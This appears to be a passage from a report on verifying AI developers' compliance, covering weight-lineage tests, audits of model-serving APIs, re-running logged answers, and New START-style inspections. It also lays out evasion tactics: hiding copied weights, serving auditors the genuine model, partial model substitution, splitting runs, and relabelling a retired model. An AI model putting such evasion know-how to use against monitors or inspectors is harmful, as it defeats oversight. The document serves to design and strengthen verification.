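Training on the same data didn't cause false alarms. Zhu and colleagues trained two models on the same data from different random starts and compared them at four stages, using four versions of the test. Only one of the 16 p-values was below 0.05, which is about what chance would produce.

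### Reordering and pruning

The basic test fails if somebody reorders the hidden units after training, which leaves the model's answers unchanged. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second version that works whatever order the units are in. In many language models, each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights, and reordering has to move both together. The second version pairs the units of the two models once using each set of weights and checks whether the pairings agree, as they should if the models are related.

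This version has no mathematical guarantee, but its results on the 141 unrelated pairs behaved like p-values, and it still identified every related pair. It also works after pruning, which makes a model smaller by removing parts of it. Meta pruned Llama 3.1 8B to make Llama 3.2 3B, and the test identified which layers of the larger model Meta kept.

Zhu and colleagues also simulated a developer who retrains one layer from scratch to hide a copy. They retrained each of a model's 32 layers in turn, and the test recognised the retrained layer every time. They call this adversary only somewhat strong, because they can't list every way to alter weights without changing the model's answers.

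Among the six files in the inventory example, the test should link the base model to its chat, coding and internal versions, and probably to the compressed copy. It would not link the small model, because distillation starts from new random weights. When the test links two models, it can't show which was derived from the other, or whether both were derived from a third. An inspector would need dated hashes to work out which came first.

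### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

In July 2025, an anonymous group called HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had derived its model Pangu Pro MoE from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Both companies had published the models' weights. For each layer of each model, the group measured how widely the attention weights, which relate words to one another, spread around their average. Across layers, the two models' measurements had a correlation of 0.927, which the group considered too high for models developed independently.

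Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, which developed Pangu, denied the claim within days. Reuters reported that month that the lab said it had not built the model by further training another company's model, and had followed the licences of the open-source code it used. Commentators had found an Alibaba copyright notice in Pangu's published code. The notice suggests that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's code, but a developer can do that and still train its own weights. An anonymous post, supposedly by a member of the lab, accused colleagues of copying Qwen, but readers had no way to check who wrote it.

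The main objection to HonestAGI's method is that a correlation of 0.927 between Pangu and Qwen means little unless unrelated models score much lower. Someone writing as a Pangu developer replied that the same calculation gave 0.84 to 0.87 for pairs that included Baichuan2-13B, a model from a third company. If those figures are right, Pangu and Qwen are only slightly more similar than usual by this measure. Smooth curves also correlate easily, so if the weights in most models spread out gradually from the first layer to the last, dozens of layers provide far fewer than dozens of independent pieces of evidence.

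HonestAGI's result justified an investigation but was too weak to support an accusation. A better test would compare individual hidden units or weight matrices and calculate how often unrelated models match as closely. Pangu's different design needn't prevent this, since Zhu and colleagues compared Mistral 7B with StripedHyena-Nous-7B, which also differ in design, and identified parts that the two probably shared. Huawei could also help settle the matter by showing an inspector its random starting weights and early checkpoints, if it committed to them during training.

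### Comparing answers

Most commercial developers keep their weights secret, so outsiders can only send questions to the models and compare the replies. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) test whether two models are related by sending both the same short, random pieces of text and counting how often they continue with the same token. They avoid texts with an obvious continuation, since almost any model would continue those the same way.

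Unrelated models also agree sometimes, so the suspect has to agree with its supposed parent significantly more often than with each of several control models. Suppose the suspect's token matches the parent's for 60% of 3,000 prompts and the closest control's for 55%. The difference is about 3.9 standard errors, which is very unlikely to be chance. With 300 prompts, it would be only 1.2 standard errors. The researchers lower the p-value threshold to account for the number of controls.

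In tests on more than 600 public models with 30 million to 4 billion parameters, the method found 80% to 90% of the derived models using 3,000 prompts, and 90% to 95% of the relationships it reported were real. Using 500 more informative prompts gave similar results. With up to 1,000 prompts, about 95% of the reported relationships were real. Beyond that, the share fell as additional prompts revealed weaker similarities between unrelated models.

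The choice of controls also matters. With only four randomly chosen controls, fewer than 10% of the relationships reported in the more varied of two collections were real. A specialised model needs controls with the same speciality. Otherwise, two separately trained medical models may look like parent and child because both have learned the same medical terms.

An experiment by Zhu and colleagues shows why a model's answers are weaker evidence than its weights. They measured how much several models' predictions differed. CodeLlama 7B is derived from Llama 2 7B, but its predictions differed more from Llama 2's than those of two unrelated models did. The weights test classified all of these pairs correctly.

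Nikolić and colleagues also assume that the suspect model's developer isn't trying to defeat the test. *Stemma* (2026), a newer test, makes the same assumption. It needs only text from the suspect model but requires detailed predictions from the supposed parent. Inspectors can use such tests to choose which weights to ask for, but a negative result wouldn't clear a developer that expected the questions.

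### Is the service running the model it names?

Many companies sell access to other developers' models. If the developer has published the weights, an inspector can run the model herself and compare its answers with those from the company's service. Gao, Liang and Guestrin did this for Llama models in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). For each of about 25 prompts, they collected an average of ten answers from the service and ten from a reference copy. They counted the positions at which two answers to the same prompt had the same character. If the service and the reference copy run the same model with the same settings, an answer from each should agree at about as many positions as two answers from the same source.

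In simulations that compared tokens instead of characters, this test had a median 77% chance of detecting changes such as weight compression. It detected swaps between unrelated models every time, but swaps between some related Llama models about three-quarters of the time.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services from nine companies and found that 11 didn't match Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than $1. They set the false-alarm rate at 1%, so they would expect fewer than one false alarm among the 31 services. The result is evidence that mismatches were common in 2024, but it may not hold for the same services today because the companies have had two years to change their systems.

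A mismatch didn't prove that a company had swapped the model, because compressed weights, watermarks in the text or a software bug could also have caused it. But some differences were large. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the reference as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

### Mixed answers and honest settings

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines how well such audits work against a dishonest provider. A program trained to recognise models by their style could tell full-precision models from compressed ones only about 50% of the time, no better than chance. When asked about themselves, models often named their family or developer, but they answered questions about their size or compression correctly less than 5% of the time.

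Providers can also send only some requests to the cheaper model. When a compressed model supplied 20% of the answers, Gao and colleagues' test detected the substitution no more often than it raised false alarms. *API-TAIL* (2026) treats low rates of substitution as the hard case and notes that they still save the provider money. Providers that recognise an audit can also use the correct model to answer the inspectors' prompts. Inspectors should therefore write prompts that look like ordinary customers' requests and send them from ordinary accounts.

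Inspectors also have to allow for legitimate differences between services. Providers choose their own temperature (a setting that controls how random the answers are), standing instructions and software, often without publishing them. *API-TAIL* warns that auditors who compare a service with a single reference copy can mistake these choices for substitution.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) measured how often this happens with an audit designed to ignore changes in settings:

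| What changed | Share flagged as substitution |
|---|---|
| **Different model** | 78% |
| **Same model, slightly different temperature** | 8% |
| **Same model, much higher temperature** | 30% |
| **Same model, no randomness** | 60% |
| **Same model, different reasoning effort** | 61% |

The audit handles small temperature changes well, but it would usually flag a provider for substitution if the provider had only changed the length of its model's reasoning. Inspectors can avoid many such false alarms by requiring providers to declare their settings and running the reference copy with the same ones. The audit also missed 22% of substitutions in which the new model answered every request.

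Token probabilities, which some services return with each answer, are stronger evidence than the text itself. Cai and colleagues found that they can reveal even that a model has been compressed, although they vary slightly between chips and software. But many providers don't offer them, and a provider hiding a substitution could stop returning them.

Trusted hardware of the kind used for Confidential Computing could instead attest which weights a server has loaded, but only if the provider agrees to use it. In a test with an 8-billion-parameter model on one H100, Confidential Computing reduced output by about 3% when the server handled 64 requests at once and by 15% when it handled one.

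### Resold access in 2026

Substitution seems to be a bigger problem among unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines "shadow APIs", which resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often to users in countries where the developers don't sell it. The paper identifies 17 such services, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers. Individuals whose identity couldn't be verified ran 15 of the services.

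Zhang and colleagues tested three popular services in depth, covering 24 combinations of service and model. They sent questions designed to bring out differences between models and compared the answers with a database of known ones. Eleven combinations (46%) failed this check, and another three differed substantially from the official model. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% correctly through Google's own service but only about 37% through the resellers.

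The researchers caution that even a match between the answers and a specific different model supports a finding of substitution without proving it. They also don't extend their results to the other 14 services, and the three they tested may have changed models since. Inspectors should therefore buy access directly from the developer, because testing safety through a reseller could lead them to clear or condemn the wrong model.

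OpenAI and Google don't publish the weights of these models, so the comparison had to use their official services as the reference. It can show that a reseller's service differs from Google's, but not whether Google is running the model it declared to a regulator. Inspectors need Google's cooperation to check that.

### Re-running logged answers

If a cooperative operator logs its requests, answers and settings, inspectors can re-run a random sample of the requests with the declared weights. If the weights are secret, they can do this in a sealed room.

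As with training, rounding makes even honest runs differ. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one model answered the same prompt 1,000 times with randomness switched off and produced 80 different answers. An inspector who required exact matches would therefore often accuse honest operators.

Their method, Token-DiFR, measures how serious each difference is. To choose a token, a model gives every candidate a score. Common software then adds random noise to each score and picks the highest total. The noise comes from a seed, a starting number that always produces the same random sequence. If the inspector uses the operator's seed, she gets the same noise, so the two runs should differ only because of rounding.

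For each token in the logged answer, the inspector calculates

difference = highest total in her run − total of the logged token in her run.

If the inspector's run gives "cat" a score of 5.02 and "dog" 5.01, and the log contains "dog", the difference is 0.01, which rounding could easily cause. If "dog" scored 2.00, the difference would be 3.02, and a different model or setting would be a more likely cause. One token is weak evidence, so the inspector averages the differences over many tokens. She sets the alarm threshold using honest runs on every type of chip the operator may use.

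More than 98% of tokens matched exactly in honest runs. The method distinguished a model compressed to 4 bits per weight from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens, or roughly 200 words. Detecting smaller changes took up to a few thousand tokens, and normal differences between chip types could hide the smallest changes. For one Qwen model running on a mixture of A100s and H200s, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 was hard to detect.

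Re-running also takes less chip time than producing the answer, because the inspector's chips can process the logged text like a prompt, often three to five times as fast as they could generate it.

A second method, Activation-DiFR, needs only two tokens to detect the same compression. The operator also records a short summary of the model's internal calculations, and the inspector compares it with her own. But an operator could take text from anywhere, run it through the declared model and record a summary that matches the inspector's. The method proves only that the declared model processed the text, not that the model wrote it. Token-DiFR is better for detecting substitution, provided that the operator can't choose a convenient seed afterwards.

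Reliable logs make it much easier to catch an operator that uses another model for some of its answers. A random sample of 300 answers would probably expose a substitute that wrote 1% of all answers, as with fake chips. In Cai and colleagues' experiment, comparing text alone missed a substitute that wrote 20%. Inspectors would still have to follow up each alarm, because false alarms would be common. If the check wrongly flagged one honest answer in 1,000, about a quarter of honest operators would have at least one answer flagged in a sample of 300. Re-running a longer stretch of the same customer's answers should usually settle such cases.

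Inspectors have to sample from everything the service sent out, because an operator that logged only answers from the declared model would pass every check. To test whether the log is complete, they need an independent record of the traffic, such as one from network taps, or they can send their own test requests and look for them in the log. They don't need the log for published models. Karvonen and colleagues show that anyone can send requests with randomness switched off, which removes the need for a seed, and compare the replies with those from a trusted copy of the model.

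### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

In March 2026 Cursor, an American company that makes software for programmers, released a model called Composer 2. The announcement didn't mention that Composer 2 was built from Kimi K2.5, an open model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A user soon noticed a model identifier containing "kimi-k2p5" in the service's traffic. Cursor then confirmed the connection, and one of its founders called the omission a mistake. Moonshot said that Cursor had used the model with permission, through a commercial arrangement with a cloud company.

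The case shows how a new product name can hide a model's origin without anyone breaking a rule. A leaked label exposed Composer 2's origin, and a more careful company would have removed the label. Cursor hadn't published the model's weights, so outsiders couldn't run a weights test. They could have compared the models' answers, but *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* covered much smaller models, most of which had probably been fine-tuned much more lightly.

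Cursor's Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the compute behind the company's final model had gone into its base, Kimi K2.5. If the base had taken 6 × 10^24 FLOP, the total would be 2.4 × 10^25. An inspector who looked only at Kimi K2.5's file would then see a model below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, although Cursor's model would be well above it. Cursor's own training would have used about three times as much compute as the base, far more than the third at which the European Commission treats a company that modifies a model as its provider. Robinson's figure is the company's own claim, and a lineage test couldn't check it, because a p-value doesn't measure how much training came later.

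### Copying, distillation and shared data

Even good evidence that two models are similar may leave the reason open.

| How the second model came about | Comparing weights | Comparing answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Fine-tuned from the first** | Related, even after 750 billion more tokens | Usually related |
| **Shares an ancestor with the first** | Related, but not how | Often related |
| **Distilled from the first** | Independent | May look related |
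| **Trained separately on similar data** | Independent | Sometimes looks related |

If two models give similar answers but have independent weights, inspectors can rule out ordinary copying with some confidence, but not distillation. None of these tests can reliably distinguish distillation from the use of similar training data. Text generated with popular models is now all over the internet, so a developer can train on a rival's answers without intending to. For the same reason, a model may output a rival's name when asked for its own.

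To establish that a new model was distilled from another (the teacher), inspectors would have to find the teacher's answers in the new model's training data or the requests for them in the teacher's logs. A developer that deliberately distilled a rival's model would probably have sent that model very many requests. But if the developer bought access through resellers like those Zhang and colleagues studied, the rival's logs would show only the resellers' accounts.

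## How would an inspection bring the separate records together?

An inspector who has used all the methods described so far has a list of chips, a set of response times, accounts of chip-hours, training records, an inventory of models and a log of answers to customers. The developer supplies most of these records and can usually make one of them look right, but the others then have to agree with it. An inspection is therefore largely a search for disagreements between the records.

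Nobody seems to have carried out a full inspection of this kind for AI, but the United States and Russia did something similar for years with nuclear missiles.

### How New START combined its records

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, took effect in February 2011. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. The treaty expired in February 2026, three years after Russia suspended its participation, so its inspection rules no longer bind either country.

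Each missile and bomber had a unique identifier, which its owner couldn't change after reporting it. The two sides exchanged complete databases every six months and reported most changes within five days. Each side gave 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuelled missile left its factory, so that the other could watch by satellite. The treaty forbade interfering with those satellites, according to a State Department (2010) fact sheet.

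*Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, an American commentary written for the Senate, gives the timetable for inspecting a missile base:

1. At least 32 hours before landing, the inspectors announced when they would arrive, but not which site they would visit.
2. Within four hours of landing, they named the site.
3. Within another hour, the host had to stop missiles, and anything large enough to hold one, from leaving.
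4. The host had 24 hours from the naming of the site to bring the inspectors there.
5. An escort stated in writing how many warheads were on each missile at the base. The inspectors then picked one missile and counted.

So the host had to commit to its numbers before it knew which missile the inspectors would pick. Emptying the base beforehand didn't help much either, because if fewer than half of its land-based missiles were there, the inspectors could switch to another site or go home without using up an inspection.

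Under New START, the United States and Russia used inspections to spot-check the records they regularly exchanged. Each country could make 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at places such as storage and repair sites. Russia had 35 inspectable sites, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, so inspectors could visit each one about every two years on average. By the time the Federation of American Scientists published *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working*, the two countries had made 328 inspections and exchanged 19,852 notifications, or about 60 notifications per inspection.

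Russia stopped sending data and notifications in February 2023, having refused inspections since 2022. The United States responded by withholding its own data. The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) expresses high confidence that Russia did not exceed the limits on a large scale in 2024. But Russia was probably close to the warhead limit and may have exceeded it by a small number at times, so the United States couldn't determine whether Russia had complied. The report acknowledges that inspections and data would not have removed all the uncertainty.

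American intelligence could still rule out a large violation without Russia's help, but not a small one. Outside observation would probably work less well for AI. Harack and colleagues consider it of limited use for checking computations, because states can't reliably see what another state's computers are doing.

### Where the comparison with missiles fails

Most of these rules would suit AI chips. A chip can have a permanent identifier, its owner can announce shipments, and stopping shipments at the loading doors would keep it in place until inspectors arrive. The treaty also kept former bases open to inspection, and the same rule would make sense for data centres that a developer says it has closed.

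Rules that stop trucks don't work for software, which can be sent over a network. A terabyte of weights takes about 80 seconds to send over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection, so a developer could replace the models on its servers many times while inspectors were travelling. Inspectors therefore need hashes that the developer handed over before it knew of the visit.

A missile also keeps its identifier, while a model's hash changes if even one weight changes. Removing a model is much harder to prove than removing a weapon. Under New START, a country could eliminate a bomber by cutting off its wing or tail, and then had to leave the pieces visible to satellites for 60 days. Deleting a model leaves no such evidence, and a copy may survive elsewhere.

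### An inspection in order

Take an invented developer, Alder, with 10,000 H100s at a northern site and 6,000 at a southern one. It has agreed to notify inspectors before training any model with more than 10^25 FLOP, and to stop using any model that fails a safety test. Inspectors are examining the last 90 days, in which 16,000 chips had 34.6 million chip-hours available. They could proceed as follows:

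1. Before the period starts, Alder declares its chips, planned training runs and models. During the period it hands over daily hashes of its checkpoints, chip logs and customer answers.
2. The inspectors announce a freeze. Both sites stop moving hardware within an hour, and Alder commits to a list of where each chip is. It also stops deleting records and changing its model inventory.
3. The inspectors draw random samples of chips, chip-hours, training intervals and answers. They treat the two sites as one pool.
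4. They send a key challenge to every chip at once and time the replies. Then they visit both sites to examine the sampled servers and run test computations.
5. They calculate the chip-hour balance, using the number of chips they have confirmed instead of the number declared.
6. They re-run samples of the training and of the logged answers, and compare the models' weights with one another.
7. They send Alder a list of everything that doesn't match. Alder has a fixed time to explain.
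8. They issue a finding, with Alder's explanations attached.

Inspectors have to count the chips before they calculate the balance. If 1,000 of the chips are fake, about 2.2 million of the available chip-hours never existed, and any work Alder listed for those hours didn't run on those chips. Inspectors should also test Alder's public models as ordinary customers for some weeks before the freeze, because Alder could change what it serves as soon as it hears of an inspection.

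In Cankaya's sealed-room design, the developer lists which hashes belong to which job, so inspectors could draw part of their sample from training jobs. The computers in the room check the list against the data, so inspectors don't need to trust it.

Inspectors need to be able to report at least three results: the records agree, they disagree in a way that Alder hasn't explained, or the inspectors can't tell. The American verdict on Russia's warheads in 2024 was inconclusive. Reporting such a case as a pass or a fail would hide the uncertainty, which is what other governments most need to know about.

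### Three attempts to mislead

**Replicas.** Alder moves 125 servers, with 1,000 chips, from the southern site to a building it hasn't declared. It leaves replicas with the original labels, as in the alleged Supermicro scheme, and lists them as spare servers that are switched off. The labels match the chip list, and the power meter shows no use, which matches the accounts. But the replicas won't work when inspectors switch them on, as real spare servers should. If inspectors pick 50 of Alder's 2,000 servers at random, they have about a 96% chance of including at least one replica.

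Without that physical test, the inspectors would depend on the challenges that chips answer with their cryptographic keys. The real chips might still answer these from the other building, and if that building was nearby, response times wouldn't reveal where the chips were. At 40% of capacity, 1,000 H100s would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 290 days.

Alder trains one model with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP but reports five separate models at 3 × 10^24 each, which is below the limit. The chip-hours balance because the chips did exactly as much work as Alder reports, and inspectors who re-run intervals from any of the five reported runs will get the declared results.

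The mismatch appears only when inspectors compare the runs. The second run starts from the first run's final weights. If Alder reused those weights unchanged, their hash is the same in both runs' records, and the inspectors don't need to see the weights themselves. If Alder altered them between runs, a lineage test should still link the two. If Alder never committed to its starting weights, the inspectors would have only hints, such as four expensive models that nobody has used.

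Alder retires a model after it fails a safety test. Two months later, after a little fine-tuning, Alder lists it as a new model trained from scratch with 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The inventory looks normal because the model has a new name and hash. Inspectors who regenerate customers' answers also find nothing wrong, because Alder is serving the weights it declared.

To expose this, inspectors have to compare the new weights with those of both retired and current models, so Alder must keep the weights of retired models under seal. If it has kept only a hash, the inspectors can compare the new model's answers with old logs, but that is weaker evidence.

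Alder could also distil the retired model by training a new one on its answers, which a comparison of weights would miss. If the retired model had 400 billion parameters, generating 100 billion tokens at 5% utilisation would take about 440,000 chip-hours. That is 1.3% of Alder's total and could easily fall within the balance's normal error. Or Alder might already have saved enough answers before it retired the model.

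| Attempt | What looks normal alone | Comparison that exposes it | What inspectors could miss if a record is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Replicas replace moved servers** | Serial numbers, power use, chip-hour balance | Chip list against a test of the servers on site | Without the test, 1,000 chips working elsewhere |
| **One run reported as five** | Compute figures, chip-hour balance, re-run samples | Each run's starting weights against the other runs' checkpoints | Without the starting weights, the link between the runs |
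| **Withdrawn model under a new name** | Inventory entry, hash, re-run answers | New weights against retired models' weights | Without the old weights, all but a resemblance in the answers |

In each case, a single check would have cleared Alder, and in the second and third, most of its records were true. More checks of the same record wouldn't have helped.

The records also have to come from different sources. Suppose a fraud has a 20% chance of getting past each of two checks. If the checks are independent, it has a 4% chance of getting past both. But if both rely on a log written by Alder's own software, a false log may get it past both, and the chance stays near 20%. Power meters, a cloud company's bills and inspectors' own purchases are therefore more useful as checks than another spreadsheet from Alder.

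Employees are another separate source. An engineer who worked on the second of the five runs would know that it didn't start from random weights. Baker and colleagues describe a way to use this knowledge without revealing secrets. The developer loads its declarations onto a computer, and the employee reads the ones about her work while representatives of both sides watch from where they can't see the screen. The inspectors take away only a hash, which proves that she read the same declarations they received. She can then tell them in private whether the declarations were true.

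### When the records disagree by accident

More comparisons also mean more false alarms. If an inspection makes 20 independent comparisons and each has a 5% chance of failing by accident, 64% of honest developers will fail at least one. If each comparison has a one in 1,000 chance of failing by accident, 2% will.

Inspectors and developers should therefore agree on tolerances in advance. The tolerance for missing chips should be zero, as it is for countable items in the nuclear material balance. The tolerances for the chip-hour balance and for re-run calculations have to be based on measurements. Cankaya wants a testing period before the system goes into use, to find out which false alarms are typical and what causes them.

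If the tolerance is published, a developer also knows how much it can hide. With a tolerance of 2%, Alder could use about 690,000 undeclared chip-hours every 90 days, or roughly 10^24 FLOP. A hidden run of 10^25 FLOP would take ten of these periods, or about two and a half years. To prevent such a run, the agreement should set a second, tighter limit on the total over several periods.

In Cankaya's design, a developer fails a check outright if it can't produce the data behind a hash or produces data that doesn't match it. It makes sense to treat missing data this severely, because otherwise a dishonest developer would be better off losing an incriminating record than showing it. Baker and colleagues similarly note that an agreement could define refusing access as a violation in itself. Because disks fail, developers should keep a second copy of all the data they have committed to. If the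 data matches its hash but re-running the work gives a different result, the developer may have declared the wrong settings, the equipment may have a fault, or the work may not have been what the developer claimed.

After finding a mismatch, inspectors would ask for access in stages. New START had a modest version of this, in which inspectors first questioned their escort. If an object or building remained unexplained, the host photographed it for the inspection report. Either country could then raise the matter in a joint commission, which was supposed to meet at least twice a year. For Alder, the stages could be the same as for unexplained chip-hours, with a laboratory examination of the hardware added near the end. Each stage needs a deadline, because a dispute over a running data centre can continue after the model it concerns is no longer in use.

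Cankaya wants the stages to lead reliably to a verdict of either technical error or malice. That may not be possible, but patterns in the errors can help. Suppose 12 of 3,000 sampled records are unreadable. If a disk failed, the 12 should come from that disk and involve many kinds of jobs. If they come from disks across the site but belong to the same training run, a disk failure is a poor explanation. It also matters whether the errors favour the developer, and whether they stop once the developer says it has fixed the cause. But a developer can stage a fault, and one plausible fault a year would prove very little.

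The checks won't deter violations if developers can dismiss anomalies as malfunctions, but the agreement will soon collapse if inspectors treat every bug as a violation. Cankaya cites the overconfident claims about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous evidence.

The effect on deterrence can be put in numbers. Cankaya borrows a rule from cryptography, in which cheating doesn't pay if

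chance of getting caught × cost of getting caught > expected gain.

If inspectors notice 90% of violations and can prove each one deliberate, the penalty has to be only about 1.1 times the gain to deter a violation. If they can prove intent in just half of those cases, and an unproven violation goes unpunished, the penalty has to be at least 2.2 times the gain. Instead of raising penalties, an agreement could respond to an unexplained mismatch with temporary measures that an honest developer could tolerate, such as more frequent inspections or a lower cap on the size of its largest runs.

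### Who should inspect?

A developer's own government has the legal power to enter buildings and demand records. It may also want its companies to win, and rival governments will suspect it of ignoring their violations. Cankaya's design assumes the worst case, in which a state and all its companies cheat together.

A rival state has a strong incentive to inspect thoroughly. New START relied on this, and all its inspectors were citizens of the inspecting country. The host could object to an inspector only for specific reasons, such as a criminal conviction or an earlier breach of the rules, so it couldn't reject inspectors for being good at their job. A rival also has reasons to spy and to exaggerate what it finds. Knowing that its own sites will be inspected too restrains it somewhat, but this works poorly if only one side has much to steal.

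Private auditors can hire people with the right skills, which a small regulator may struggle to do. But the developer usually chooses and pays the auditors, which creates the same conflict of interest as in Megaspeed's chip census. A regulator could reduce this conflict by assigning auditors itself and paying them from a fee charged to all developers.

Chip makers know which keys they put in which chips and who bought the chips. But they earn their money from the companies under inspection. Under Nvidia's plan for on-site inspections, for instance, Nvidia would be checking its own customers. Reporting a diverted shipment may also expose a chip maker's own failures. Chip makers are therefore better suited to supplying sales records and helping identify hardware than to judging the results of an inspection.

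An international body like the IAEA would suit an agreement among many countries, few of which could afford their own inspectors. No single government would control it, but its members would fund and staff it, and the powerful ones could withhold funding or slow its decisions. It would also have to hire specialists from a small pool, many of whom have worked for the companies they would inspect.

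Auditors assigned by a regulator seem the best choice for domestic rules. Between two hostile powers, mutual inspection is more credible, and a neutral body could keep the chip registry and draw the samples. Inspectors shouldn't decide punishments alone. Baker and colleagues warn that verification can centralise information and power, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

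### Protecting trade secrets

New START let the host cover its warheads during an inspection, as long as inspectors could still count them. Only the host could use a camera, and it could examine the inspectors' equipment and impound anything that seemed to have a purpose other than inspection. Inspectors couldn't publish what they learned unless both governments agreed.

Under one of the treaty's protections, inspectors could communicate with the host's staff only through the escort. This rule would harm an AI inspection by preventing inspectors from interviewing Alder's engineers in private.

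The sealed room described earlier protects software roughly as the covers protected warheads. If a sample passes, Cankaya proposes releasing only the hashes that the inspectors asked about. Even failures can leak information, because an inspector's machine could produce them deliberately as signals, each carrying one bit. The two sides would therefore agree on how many failures to allow before investigating. Baker and colleagues add a protection borrowed from the IAEA, in which the site's owner may open some of the inspectors' measuring devices, chosen at random, to check that they do nothing but measure.

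Someone who has the chip count, the hours spent on each run and the list of models can work out what a developer is about to release, though each record may be fairly harmless on its own. The comparisons should therefore take place inside the sealed room wherever possible, and only the mismatches should leave it. For Alder's divided run, the inspectors would need to learn that two hashes were the same, but not how large the model was or what it had learned.
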